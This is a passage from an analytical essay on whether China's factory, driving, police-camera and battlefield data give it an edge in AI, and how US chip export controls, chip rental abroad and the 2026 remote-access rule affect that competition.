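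Someone still has to train the model that the factory fine-tunes. Luong lists the training compute of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 350,000 times that of the fine-tuning in this example. *Mind to Hand* (2025) notes that robot developers, too, often inherit their model's size from the foundation model they build on. The physical loop therefore depends on a few developers with many chips continuing to publish their models. If chip controls slowed those developers, factories could keep using the models already published but would wait longer for better ones.

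### Does the data come back?

Users of a downloaded model can keep their data to themselves, so the physical loop may improve a factory's own model without improving Qwen. In the Guangdong case, camera data improved inspection, but Luong doesn't report that the improved system then collected better data, or that any other factory benefited from it.

It is also unclear whether China uses AI more widely than the United States. Luong cites a Microsoft estimate that 16.3 percent of people in China used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28.3 percent in the United States. The estimate covers China less thoroughly and provides little information about factories, where China may well be ahead.

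According to *Teach and Grow* (2026), studies of robot learning measure how a model improves with more training data before deployment or more computation during a task, but they don't directly measure how a robot at work turns each new experience into lasting skill. The physical loop requires robots to do this.

Small experiments show that such a loop can work. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a system in which several robots send their experience, including human corrections, to one central learner. One robot took about 174 minutes to reach an 80 percent success rate, while four robots reached it in 72 minutes, 2.4 times as fast.

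According to *Physical AI*, these loops have worked best where success is easy to detect. In one early project, up to 14 robots made more than 800,000 attempts to grasp objects, and each robot could automatically detect whether it was holding something. An inspection camera has no such signal, so if it misses a defect, somebody has to find and report it later before the model can learn from the mistake. Reinforcement learning has the same limit in office work and design.

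### Why most factory data stays narrow

In *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024), Sartor and Thompson combined results from 327 papers and found that robots generally perform better with more data, larger models and more compute. But the kind of data also matters a great deal. In one study that *Physical AI* describes, robots handled unfamiliar places and objects better when their training data covered more places and objects. Extra demonstrations in places already covered eventually stopped helping. Using this result, four people collected enough data in one afternoon to train robots that succeeded about 90 percent of the time at two tasks in new surroundings.

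Factories are designed to avoid that kind of variety. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. Most industrial robots still follow a script or a remote operator. The country with the most factories can therefore have an enormous amount of data about a few movements.

Robots that do use AI seldom show that they can apply a skill to new objects. Rivière and Denain found demonstrations of robots using keys, lacing shoes and putting earphones into a case, but almost none in which the robot then handled a different lock, shoe or case. The leading companies start from a broadly trained model, then fine-tune it for each hard task. The American company Physical Intelligence collected less than nine hours of data per task for most of one set of household challenges, and its robots succeeded about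 half the time.

However, varied data from many workplaces can improve a general model. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) tested a robot model called GO-1 after pre-training on different numbers of demonstrations. Its average score, out of 1, rose from 0.28 with no pre-training to 0.47 with 100,000 demonstrations, 0.53 with 250,000 and 0.58 with a million. The gains slowed quickly. Between 100,000 and a million demonstrations, the gap to a perfect score fell from 0.53 to 0.42. At that rate, halving the remaining gap would take about a thousand times as many demonstrations.

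Broad pre-training also reduces the local data needed for a new task. In a Toyota Research Institute study, a pre-trained model used a third to a fifth as much task data to match a model trained only on that task. This helps both manufacturers with many factories and newcomers with few.

### Precision is the exception

A robot can cope with many objects and still be clumsy. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) treats breadth and precision as largely separate problems, and says that a robot's precision depends on its manipulation data even when web data has taught it to recognise new objects. *Physical AI* gives a formula, fitted to simulated tasks, for the number of demonstrations needed to reach a fixed success rate:

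log(demonstrations) = m/(P − c) + n

P is the error the task allows, c is the smallest error the robot system can achieve, and m and n are fitted constants. Suppose a task that allows an error 2 millimetres above c needs 10 times as many demonstrations as a very easy task. A task that allows 1 millimetre above c would then need 100 times as many, and one that allows half a millimetre would need 10,000 times as many. A better camera or a more skilled demonstrator can lower c, so at some point the manufacturer should buy better equipment instead of recording more data.

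The Chinese battery maker CATL already uses humanoid robots to plug connectors into battery packs and, according to Rivière and Denain, claims 99 percent reliability at human speed. The connectors hang on flexible cables, which are notoriously hard for robots to handle because they twist and sag. Recordings from that production line would be hard for a foreign rival to reproduce and useful to anyone else whose robots handle such cables.

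### Getting physical data without a factory

The largest robot dataset described in these sources belongs to Generalist AI, an American company. In November 2025, its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of recordings from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces around the world, growing by more than 10,000 hours a week. By April 2026 the company had half a million hours. It gathered the data with its own devices and a network of partners, so it didn't need a national manufacturing base.

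People can also record training data for robots by wearing cameras. In one comparison in *Physical AI*, an hour of video from a head-mounted camera gave about 1,400 demonstrations, compared with 135 from an hour of steering a robot by remote control. An extra hour of the video also improved the robot more than an extra hour of robot data. *EgoScale* (2026) found that robots' skill with their hands kept improving as the developers added more such video, with no sign of diminishing returns within the range tested. Chinese developers can use this approach, but so can anyone else who pays people to wear cameras.

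Simulation lets a developer use chips to produce some physical data. For its humanoid model GR00T N1, Nvidia generated 780,000 simulated movements in 11 hours, the equivalent of about 6,500 hours of human demonstration. Another team pre-trained a robot model only on 630,000 simulated movements, and the model matched one of the same design trained largely on data from real robots. On four tasks, fewer than 1,600 simulated examples were as useful as 200 real ones.

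These results come mostly from tasks such as grasping and moving objects, where success depends on shapes and positions. Simulators model friction, soft materials and cables less accurately. In experiments with a robot pushing objects across a table, simulated data raised success two- to sevenfold when real data was scarce, but the gains levelled off unless researchers also added real data. A lead in chips can therefore make up for missing factory data in simple handling, but much less in work like CATL's.

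### Who keeps the records?

Varied data requires many workplaces, so the physical loop would be strongest if Chinese companies pooled their records. Some publish data, including the robot maker AgiBot, whose dataset has about a million recordings of 100 robots doing 217 tasks. Users must register and can't use the data commercially, but American researchers can study it as easily as Chinese ones. The American-led DROID dataset, with 76,000 recordings from 564 scenes, is open to everyone.

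If manufacturers keep the records that give them an edge, each has to improve its AI with its own data. For China as a whole to gain a lasting lead, its companies would have to share data with each other but not with foreigners. Officials are trying to encourage such sharing, but Luong accepts that data security law limits what companies can exchange.

Equipment suppliers may be able to avoid this problem. A company that installs inspection systems or robots in a hundred factories could train on data from all of them, if its contracts allow, without any factory giving data directly to a competitor. Its advantage would depend on how many customers it has, and China has more factories to sell to.

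### The computing power that robots and cars need

Robot models have so far used little computing power. Epoch AI finds that the largest models for robotic manipulation typically train with about 1 percent of the compute of frontier models in other fields. Training Helix, from the American company Figure AI, took 8.8 × 10²² FLOP in early 2025. A thousand H100s at 40 percent of their peak speed could train it in two and a half days, so chip controls would not prevent a Chinese company from training such a model.

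This may change as datasets grow. Generalist AI found that models with one billion parameters stopped improving as it added data, while models with six and seven billion kept improving. Most of its measurements are prediction errors on its own tasks, although robots also succeeded more often in blind tests. If the pattern holds, more recordings will be of little use to a company that can't train and run larger models.

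The need for chips is clearer in driving. *Physical AI* reports a study by Baniodeh and colleagues that used 500,000 hours of driving to train models that predict traffic and plan a route through it. The best model size grew 1.5 times as fast as the amount of data. By the six-operations rule,

compute ∝ data¹·⁵ × data = data²·⁵.

Ten times the driving data then requires a model 32 times as large and about 320 times the compute, compared with 100 times the compute for text under Hoffmann's scaling law. A carmaker with a huge fleet would therefore need many chips to make full use of its recordings. It would also have to run the larger model on a car's computer, or use it to train a smaller model that can run there.

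Cars are otherwise the best example of the loop that Luong describes. Fleets record driving data during ordinary use, which makes it far cheaper than demonstrations by robot operators. Roads are also much more varied than production lines. Companies keep their data secret, and laws that hold vehicle data in one country can also keep foreign rivals out.

### What police contracts did for face recognition

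The strongest causal evidence that access to data helps companies build more AI products comes from China and concerns an older kind of AI, face recognition. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) studied companies that sold this technology to the police. These contracts could give companies access to huge amounts of street video that nobody else could collect.

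A simple comparison of companies with and without contracts would be misleading, because a contract also brings money, prestige and political connections. The economists therefore compared companies that all had police contracts. They called a contract data-rich if the local authorities had bought more high-resolution cameras per person than the median, and data-scarce otherwise. Of the companies whose first government contract came from the police, 387 had data-rich contracts and 532 had data-scarce ones. The effect of the extra data is

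(change after a data-rich contract) − (change after a data-scarce contract).

Three years after their first contract, companies with data-scarce contracts had released about 5.8 more commercial products than before, and those with data-rich contracts about 7.7 more, after adjusting for industry-wide trends. The difference of 1.9 products (95 percent interval roughly 0.8 to 2.9) is 20.2 percent of the number they had before the contract. Data-rich contracts also led to 2.9 more products for government customers, an increase of 51.9 percent.

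The companies with data-rich contracts were older and had more capital, so they might have grown faster anyway. But the two groups had not been diverging before the contracts. The result also held after Beraja and colleagues adjusted for the companies' earlier output and funding, the value of the contract and the wealth of the area. It still held when they excluded Beijing and Shanghai, or contracts in a company's home province.

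In Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage* (2022), Yang said the likely reason is that the same algorithm works for police and commercial customers. A company that develops software to track a face across street cameras can sell much the same software to a shop.

The study has limits even for face recognition. The economists counted software registrations, which don't measure each product's quality or profitability, and used the number of cameras as a stand-in for the data a company received. A program sorted the products by customer, with a median accuracy of 72 percent. The study also compares companies within China, so the 20 percent is not an estimate of how much police data raised the country's total output. Some of the extra sales may have come at the expense of other Chinese companies, and the economists warn that giving data to chosen firms could discourage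 new ones.

The result applies poorly to general language models, which learn mainly from public text. More street video would do little to improve their reasoning or programming. The result applies better where one organisation holds data with no good substitute and a company can use the resulting model for other customers. Beraja and colleagues suggest satellite and health data as examples.

Factory data often meets only half of this condition. A model trained to find scratches on one company's phone cases may be no use to a maker of car seats. Face recognition software trained in one city works in another, because faces are much the same in every city. Driving, medical scans and cable handling are closer to face recognition, because many customers have the same problems.

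### Which uses have a competition of their own?

| Use | Can rivals get equally useful data? | Need for chips | Separate competition for data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection on one production line | Rarely, but few of them need it | Very low | Only between companies making similar goods |
| Picking up and moving objects | Yes, from simulation, video and handheld devices | Low so far | Hardly |
| Precise assembly, cables and soft materials | Only from similar work | Low so far | Yes, if a company can use the data at many sites |
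| General-purpose robots | Yes, but at great expense | Rising with the amount of data | Yes, though a country doesn't need a large industry to compete |
| Driving | Mostly from a fleet of their own | High, and rising faster than the amount of data | Yes, but closely linked to the one for chips |
| Face recognition from police cameras | No | Not measured in the study | Yes |

China's factories could give it the clearest advantage in precise assembly, where simulation works poorly and a useful model needs few advanced chips. Luong is right that chip controls have little effect there. But in driving and general-purpose robots, companies need more compute to benefit from more data, so a chip shortage would reduce what China gains from its vehicles and robots.

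## Is military data a competition of its own?

Military data is a competition of its own for weapons and sensors that have to recognise an enemy. The clearest case is Ukraine, which trades access to its combat recordings for help from its allies. But armed forces increasingly use commercial language models for translation, staff work and cyber operations. The American lead in chips carries over to those tasks if the armed forces adopt new models quickly.

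### Data that commerce doesn't produce

A drone that finds tanks on its own needs training images of them from above, at night and through a thermal camera. Sonar software needs recordings of submarines, and radar software needs the echoes of particular ships and aircraft. Companies don't collect this data in their ordinary business, and civilian data that seems similar may not help. *The Geopolitics of Data* gives the example of traffic data from civilian cars, which would not help a self-driving tank cross shell-pocked ground.

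People under attack also behave in ways that traffic cameras don't record. Many drone missions fail because of electronic warfare, such as jamming of the radio link to the pilot. A drone that could track its target on its own wouldn't need that link, according to a commentary in Lawfare. To train such a drone, developers want footage of targets trying to escape. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* describes recordings of soldiers jumping aside and drivers swerving.

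Equipment records are less unusual. An air force that wants to predict engine failures needs much the same kind of log as an airline, though for different engines.

### Why the total says little

Kai-Fu Lee's comparison of China to Saudi Arabia found its way into the military debate too. RAND's *The United States Can Achieve AI Dominance with Its Allies* (2020) reports that Chinese experts saw a durable advantage in their country's large population and lax privacy controls. In the same year CSET's *Messier than Oil* argued that this was the wrong way to compare armed forces:

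1. A military AI system has a particular job, so only data for that job counts. A country's total output of raw data says almost nothing about it.
2. Data is useful once somebody has stored it digitally, cleaned it, labelled it and prepared it for training. The country that gets this far first for a given application can move faster on that application.
3. Military needs depend on the environment, and commercial data and models transfer poorly. China's access to its companies' data is therefore unlikely to give it an advantage in operations.
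4. Newer methods may need less real-world data, although it is unclear how well they suit military needs.

General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, made a similar distinction. He conceded that China was ahead in data and speed of adoption. But according to Business Insider, he thought the data China gathers from its own society differs greatly from the video American forces recorded in Afghanistan and Iraq.

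The third step still holds for sensor data, but less well for language models. In 2020, a military AI system was usually one model for one task. Since then, both armed forces have begun to use commercial language models for many tasks.

### From a recording to a working weapon

*From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) compares building a military model to climbing a ladder. The rungs, any of which can break, are a successful software project, then a successful data project, then a successful machine learning project.

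The first difficulty is collecting the data. China hasn't fought a war in more than four decades. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a CSET report, reviews 59 Chinese articles from 2020 to 2022 that discuss obstacles to military AI. Some of the writers worry that China has no combat data for training weapons, and that exercises lack the scale and intensity of real fighting. The United States has years of video from Afghanistan and Iraq, but its enemies there had no modern navy or air force, so the footage would be of limited use in a war over Taiwan.

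A navy can collect some of the training data it needs in peacetime. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 requests for AI-related goods and services that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. Many were for software to recognise submarines by their sound. Others were for measurements of underwater noise, salinity and temperature, and for the storage and computing power to use them. A navy can take these measurements with ships and sensors. Recordings of the submarines themselves are harder to get, because American submarines tend to be quieter than Chinese ones and a navy can't record a submarine it doesn't detect.

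Next, developers have to get hold of the data. A paper from the Dalian Naval Academy in Bresnick's collection says that some Chinese military data is on paper and seldom digitised. Other writers describe trouble sharing data between services and weapons systems. American forces have had similar problems. An older article in War on the Rocks says that a typical analyst spends up to 80 percent of their time finding, accessing and cleaning data.

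Classification makes access even harder, because rules that keep data from an enemy can also keep it from a country's own developers. In GovCIO Media's *Military Leaders Say AI Needs Better Data to Reach the Battlefield*, Robert Shaffer, a senior intelligence official at US Space Command, names adopting AI as his command's toughest challenge. His staff have to run AI in the right secure environment and still give it the data it needs. No comparable measurements exist of how well each country shares its data. Bresnick's articles describe what Chinese experts feared before 2023, and those fears may no longer be accurate.

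Somebody then has to label the recordings, for instance by drawing a box around each tank. Several Chinese writers doubt that anyone can do this reliably with battle data, because battles are confusing and the enemy tries to deceive. If an analyst labels a decoy as a real tank, the model learns to mistake decoys for real tanks.

Even an accurate model can fail in the field. Grossman and Goldman list these problems: models never leave the laboratory, they need data that isn't available when they are used, or their operators don't have enough training. An enemy can also attack every step in the process.

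Their best example of success is a cheap Ukrainian drone that can keep following a target despite Russian jamming. The pilot picks the target before the drone comes within range of the jamming, and software stores the patch of pixels that shows it. In each new frame, the software finds the patch most likely to show the same object and steers towards it. More expensive weapons have used this technique since the 1970s. Ukraine's achievement was to put it into mass-produced drones, which did not require a frontier model.

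### Ukraine's battlefield data

*Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) reports that Ukraine has more than two million hours of footage, or 228 years, and adds more than five terabytes every day. Far less of it is labelled. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that its Avengers Labs platform holds five million annotated frames showing tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. At 30 frames a second, that would be 46 hours of video. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so nobody would label them all, but the difference illustrates CSET's point about raw totals.

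The ministry used the frames to train a detection system for DELTA, the software in which Ukrainian forces track the battlefield. The system processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and, according to the ministry, detects 70 percent of enemy targets in real time. Vialko's *Ukrainian Armed Forces identify 12,000 targets weekly using AI* gave an earlier figure of 12,000 detections a week. The ministry doesn't say how often the system raises a false alarm, or how well it would do if trained on half the frames. The results show that the system is useful at the front, but not how much of its success comes from the size of the dataset.

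Training such a system takes few chips. Suppose a detector performs 100 billion operations per frame in use and three times as many in training. A hundred passes over five million frames then take 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which one Nvidia H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed would finish in about four days. Chip controls can't keep an army from getting that much computing power, but a rival without the frames would have trouble finding a substitute for them.

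A second platform, the Brave1 Dataroom, concentrates on aerial targets. Ukraine built it with the American company Palantir, and Gosselin-Malo reported on it in January 2026 in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*. By June, more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access to its visual and thermal recordings, according to *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. They use the recordings mainly to build drones that intercept Russia's Shahed attack drones. The ministry says one developer in the Brave1 programme can automate 95 percent of the interception process, but that figure doesn't measure how many Shaheds the drones bring down.

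In March 2026 Ukraine announced that it would open its battlefield data to allies who train drone software (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*, 2026). An agreement with Germany followed in April. On 24 August Britain became the first foreign partner to join Avengers Labs, and a month later its defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses.

Ukraine sets strict terms for access to its military data. Applicants may not have owners or managers with ties to Russia, own businesses there or be under sanctions. Ukraine removes identifying details and delays the data's release to protect soldiers who are still fighting. British companies must work inside a secure system and can't download the dataset, according to *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026).

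Because the frames stay inside the system, Ukraine can share them with many partners and still refuse the next applicant. But its control may not be complete. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'* (Hale, 2026) describes an American company, Enabled Intelligence, that plans to train models on 500,000 hours of video. The company doesn't disclose exactly who supplies the footage, according to RBC-Ukraine, but says approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries already have access.

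In return, Britain offers Ukraine help from its universities, researchers and technology companies. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* describes two pilot projects. One combines Ukrainian data with British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that guard military bases, and perhaps later airports and prisons. The other explores low-power AI chips for drones. So a country with few chips of its own can trade scarce data for help with hardware, although neither project has published results.

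The data should help NATO countries most in a land war with many drones. It would be much less useful to them for finding ships and submarines near Taiwan. Russia is also recording the war, and if it shared its footage with China, the footage would partly make up for the Chinese military's lack of combat experience.

### What general models can do without military data

*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) makes the strongest argument that chips also decide the competition in military AI. The Chinese military gets the country's best models from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba rather than building them itself, and those companies trained many of them on American-designed chips. Anything that slows the companies should therefore slow the military too.

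Procurement documents show that the Chinese military wants to use AI models for many purposes. In August 2025 one unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate, extract information, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. The military also sought a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui wanted a training ground for cyber operations with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Other requests were for chips, including sixteen H100s for a laboratory that models electromagnetic and infrared signatures.

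A request doesn't prove that anyone delivered a working system, and McFaul and Bresnick say they can't tell how many American chips the Chinese military uses. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the military can't rely on them. The documents show that some units want them anyway, but sixteen chips are a trivial share of the roughly two million H100 equivalents China had at the end of 2025. Chip controls would affect the military mainly through the next generation of commercial models, and they can't take back models Chinese companies have already published.

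The Pentagon relies on commercial models at least as heavily. Its GenAI.mil platform started with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok in late summer 2026 for three million military and civilian staff, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported that more than two million people used the platform in one week in September. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, counted about 500,000 heavy users. These figures measure how many people use the models, not whether the models improve anyone's work.

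According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon was deploying military-tuned versions of frontier models for classified work. Its plan to move all of that work off one supplier within weeks suggests that commercial models can replace one another fairly easily, but there is no such substitute for Ukraine's footage.

| Task | What the model mainly learns from | Does the lead in chips carry over? |
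|---|---|---|
| Translation, summaries, staff documents | General text | Yes |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Code, with automatic checks | Mostly |
| Planning and advice to commanders | General text, plus secret reports supplied at the time of use | Partly |
| Predicting equipment failures | A force's own maintenance records | Hardly |
| Recognising vehicles and drones | Labelled combat footage | Hardly |
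| Detecting submarines | Sonar recordings and ocean measurements | Only partly, since processing them takes substantial computing power |

Even in cyber work, the largest model isn't always necessary. Grossman and Goldman note that smaller, specialised models found some of the same serious flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model found in the spring of 2026. Mythos may still have a large advantage, but a country with fewer chips can still find serious flaws.

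Planning is the hardest task to classify. A general model can draft a plan without any military training data, but nobody can test a battle plan the way a programmer tests code. Grossman and Goldman call the lack of good data a fundamental limitation for language models in warfare. The model also needs current information about friendly and enemy forces, most of it secret. Oliverio (2026), in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*, reports that the military version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil handles controlled but unclassified information, so planners can't give it their secret reports.

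The American lead in general models is also short enough that slow procurement could cancel it. Chinese models trail by about seven months on average, and many of the Chinese requests allow only three to six months for delivery. If the Pentagon took seven months longer than the Chinese military to put a new model into service, both would be using models of about the same quality.

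## What do export controls on chips achieve when data and models can cross borders?

Export controls make computing power scarce for Chinese developers, which slows their research and limits how many users they can serve. But a developer can send its data abroad, train a model on chips there, and bring the finished model home. By rough estimates, Chinese companies recently got about half of their computing power from smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Closing both routes would probably set Chinese models back by a few months.

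### Why restrict chips?

Under the scaling laws, a developer who loses half its chips can't make up for the loss with more text of the same quality. Withholding chips from a rival therefore also makes its data, researchers and electricity less useful. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) adds that know-how is much harder to contain than chips. DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI's first reasoning model a little over four months after OpenAI released it. Many people believe DeepSeek learned from OpenAI, either through distillation or conversations at Silicon Valley parties.

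The argument works only if the United States can keep the chips away from Chinese developers, and its rules have left large gaps.

### Four years of rules

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It revised the controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Chips designed for running finished models, such as the H20, still reached China, and RAND criticized officials for taking months to act despite warnings. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) tightened the limits on chipmaking equipment. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, that rule also covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory AI chips depend on.

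In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to control chip exports worldwide through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which also restricted exports of the parameters of certain advanced closed models. American companies and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the framework.

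A year later the administration partly reopened sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began to consider licences for chips like Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Under conditions in the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of those to American customers, and may not take factory capacity away from American orders. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so every 100,000 sold there would add 5 percent to the two million H100 equivalents that China had at the end of 2025.

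In June 2026 BIS confirmed that companies headquartered in China need a licence for advanced chips anywhere outside the United States (Crowell & Moring, 2026). A Chinese company could not buy chips for its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but it could still rent chips that somebody else had bought.

### Taking the data to the chips

Renting has become a large part of China's supply of computing power. The South China Morning Post's estimate for 2026 was the equivalent of a million H100s rented in foreign clouds. Combining it with Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling gives a rough breakdown of the supply.

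| Source of Chinese companies' computing power | H100 equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chips and legal imports | 1.3 million | 45 percent |
| Smuggled chips | 0.7 million | 22 percent |
| Chips rented abroad | 1 million | 33 percent |

The figures for chips in China are from the end of 2025. China has added more since, so the share of rented chips is probably somewhat lower than a third.

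A developer who rents chips abroad has to get its data to them. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, describes how one company did this. In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. The engineers had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and the training program, because major changes would be difficult once the data was abroad. They later flew home with several hundred gigabytes of data, including the new model's parameters.

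The engineers chose suitcases because sending 80 terabytes over the internet could have taken months. At 100 megabits per second, it would take about 74 days. Even all the text used to pre-train K2-Horizon, a large language model, would fill only about 60 terabytes at around four bytes per token, and the finished model fits on a single drive.

Huang and Lin named neither the company nor the data centre. Malaysia's government said it was checking the account, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). It is also unclear whether anyone broke American rules, because several intermediaries usually stand between Nvidia and the final user. The Chinese company had first worked through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia and its vendors began to check users more strictly, the data centre asked the Chinese company to use a Malaysian company instead, and it registered one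 with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent.

Other Chinese companies were renting too. Huang and Lin reported that a Beijing technology firm took over a lease for 200 servers that a Malaysian data centre had meant for an American cloud company.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Commerce Department has since extended its controls to rented chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China.

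The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is around 760 H100s per data centre or group of linked data centres.

At 40 percent of peak speed, 760 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in three months, slightly more than K2-Horizon's pre-training took. They would need seven years for a training run as large as Epoch AI estimates GPT-5's was. A Chinese developer could also spread small experiments over several unlinked data centres. The 300 servers in Malaysia would exceed the limit if their chips were H100s. At the usual eight chips per server, they held about 2,400, three times as many as the rule allows.

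Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. It abolishes most of the 2025 framework, including the special export category for model parameters, so American policy now concentrates on the chips developers use for training.

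Enforcement depends on finding out who the customer really is. The Malaysian company with the offshore parent would fall under the rule if its ultimate parent were Chinese, but an exporter looking at its three Malaysian directors might not know this. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes a recent failure. Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, was under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. According to reports that Rhodium cites, the Commerce Department delayed for months and blacklisted the company only on 23 November, after the case had become a public scandal.

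### Tesla's recordings

Tesla had the opposite problem from the engineers with the suitcases. It trains its driving software at a large data centre in Texas, using video from customers' cars, but China would not let it send Chinese video there. Elon Musk also said in January 2025 that "the U.S. government won't let us do training in China" (Fortune, 2025). He didn't say which rule he meant, but it was likely the chip controls, which require a licence to ship advanced chips to China. Tesla instead trained in simulation, using public internet videos of Chinese streets.

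Tesla opened a training centre in China in February 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla now has AI training capability in China*. *特斯拉中国回应 FSD 上海数据中心“撤离”传闻* (杨, 2026) reports that the centre is in Shanghai's Lingang district and that Tesla keeps its Chinese data in the country. A Tesla vice president said the centre had enough computing power to develop driver assistance, but gave no details of the hardware. Tesla may have obtained an export licence, used weaker American chips or bought Chinese ones.

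On 4 December 2026 Tesla announced an upgrade that lets its cars handle Chinese city streets under a driver's supervision. BYD and brands backed by Huawei had already offered similar functions in many models, according to AsiaOne's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* (2026). The restrictions on data and training only partly explain Tesla's delay, since it also waited a long time for regulators to approve the software.

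Tesla had all the computing power it needed in Texas and owned the recordings from its cars in China, but for at least a year it couldn't use that computing power on those recordings. If American chip rules were part of the obstacle, they reduced the value of an American company's own data.

### How short of chips are Chinese developers?

Leading Chinese laboratories say that the controls hold them back by leaving them short of computing power. Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the impact of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Executives who want to buy chips have a reason to stress the shortage, but they also have a reason to play it down, since they need to reassure investors.

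A lack of money also contributes to the gap in computing power. Chan told Congress that limited capital, as well as export controls, constrains Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups. Alibaba plans to spend about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent around $80 billion in 2025. Alibaba might spend more if it could buy better chips, but part of the gap would probably remain if the controls were lifted.

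The most specific evidence comes from people close to two Chinese developers, in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, and expects to take a year or more if it loses all access to chips abroad. If each model takes a similar amount of computing power, Moonshot gets at least half of its computing power abroad, compared with about a third for Chinese companies as a whole.

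Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, in November. One person blamed the delay partly on American companies' better defences against distillation, and said the new rule could push the release into 2027. Unnamed people made these forecasts a week after the rule took effect, well before the deadline for existing services. Moonshot's prediction will be easy to check in 2027.

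### American chips that serve Chinese models

Export controls should hurt a developer most when it has to serve many users, but Chinese developers can avoid much of that burden abroad by publishing their models for others to run. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick and two colleagues (2026) count at least 16 companies outside China, including Amazon, that offer DeepSeek's latest model. Many of these services run on American chips in American-owned data centres.

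The new rule covers computing power provided to Chinese companies, so it doesn't seem to stop an American provider from running a DeepSeek model for a customer in Brazil. Chinese developers gain influence and sometimes money when other companies run their models. Moonshot, for example, requires companies that serve Kimi K3 and have more than $20 million in annual sales to negotiate terms with it, but Moonshot doesn't automatically get the users' data.

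Bresnick and his colleagues consider American policy contradictory because it promotes American chips around the world but also aims for American models to win. Chinese chips couldn't replace American ones soon, because China can't make enough advanced chips even for its own companies.

### Do the controls backfire?

Critics argue that Chinese laboratories become more efficient when chips are scarce. Z.AI may be an example. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs as well as models with two to three trillion. AI Futures Project doubts that such gains can make up for a shortage of chips, because companies constantly copy each other's methods, the United States is probably ahead in any that stay secret, and researchers need chips to test new ideas.

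A more serious objection is that the controls help Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang has argued that tighter rules speed up China's self-reliance, while sales keep it dependent on American technology. CNAS warned in 2025 that Chinese investment, including close to $100 billion through one state fund, could eventually create a supply chain beyond American control. Anthropic replies that China launched its main chip programmes years before the controls. Those programmes show that China wanted its own chips anyway, but the controls also stopped Huawei's strongest competitor from selling its best products in China.

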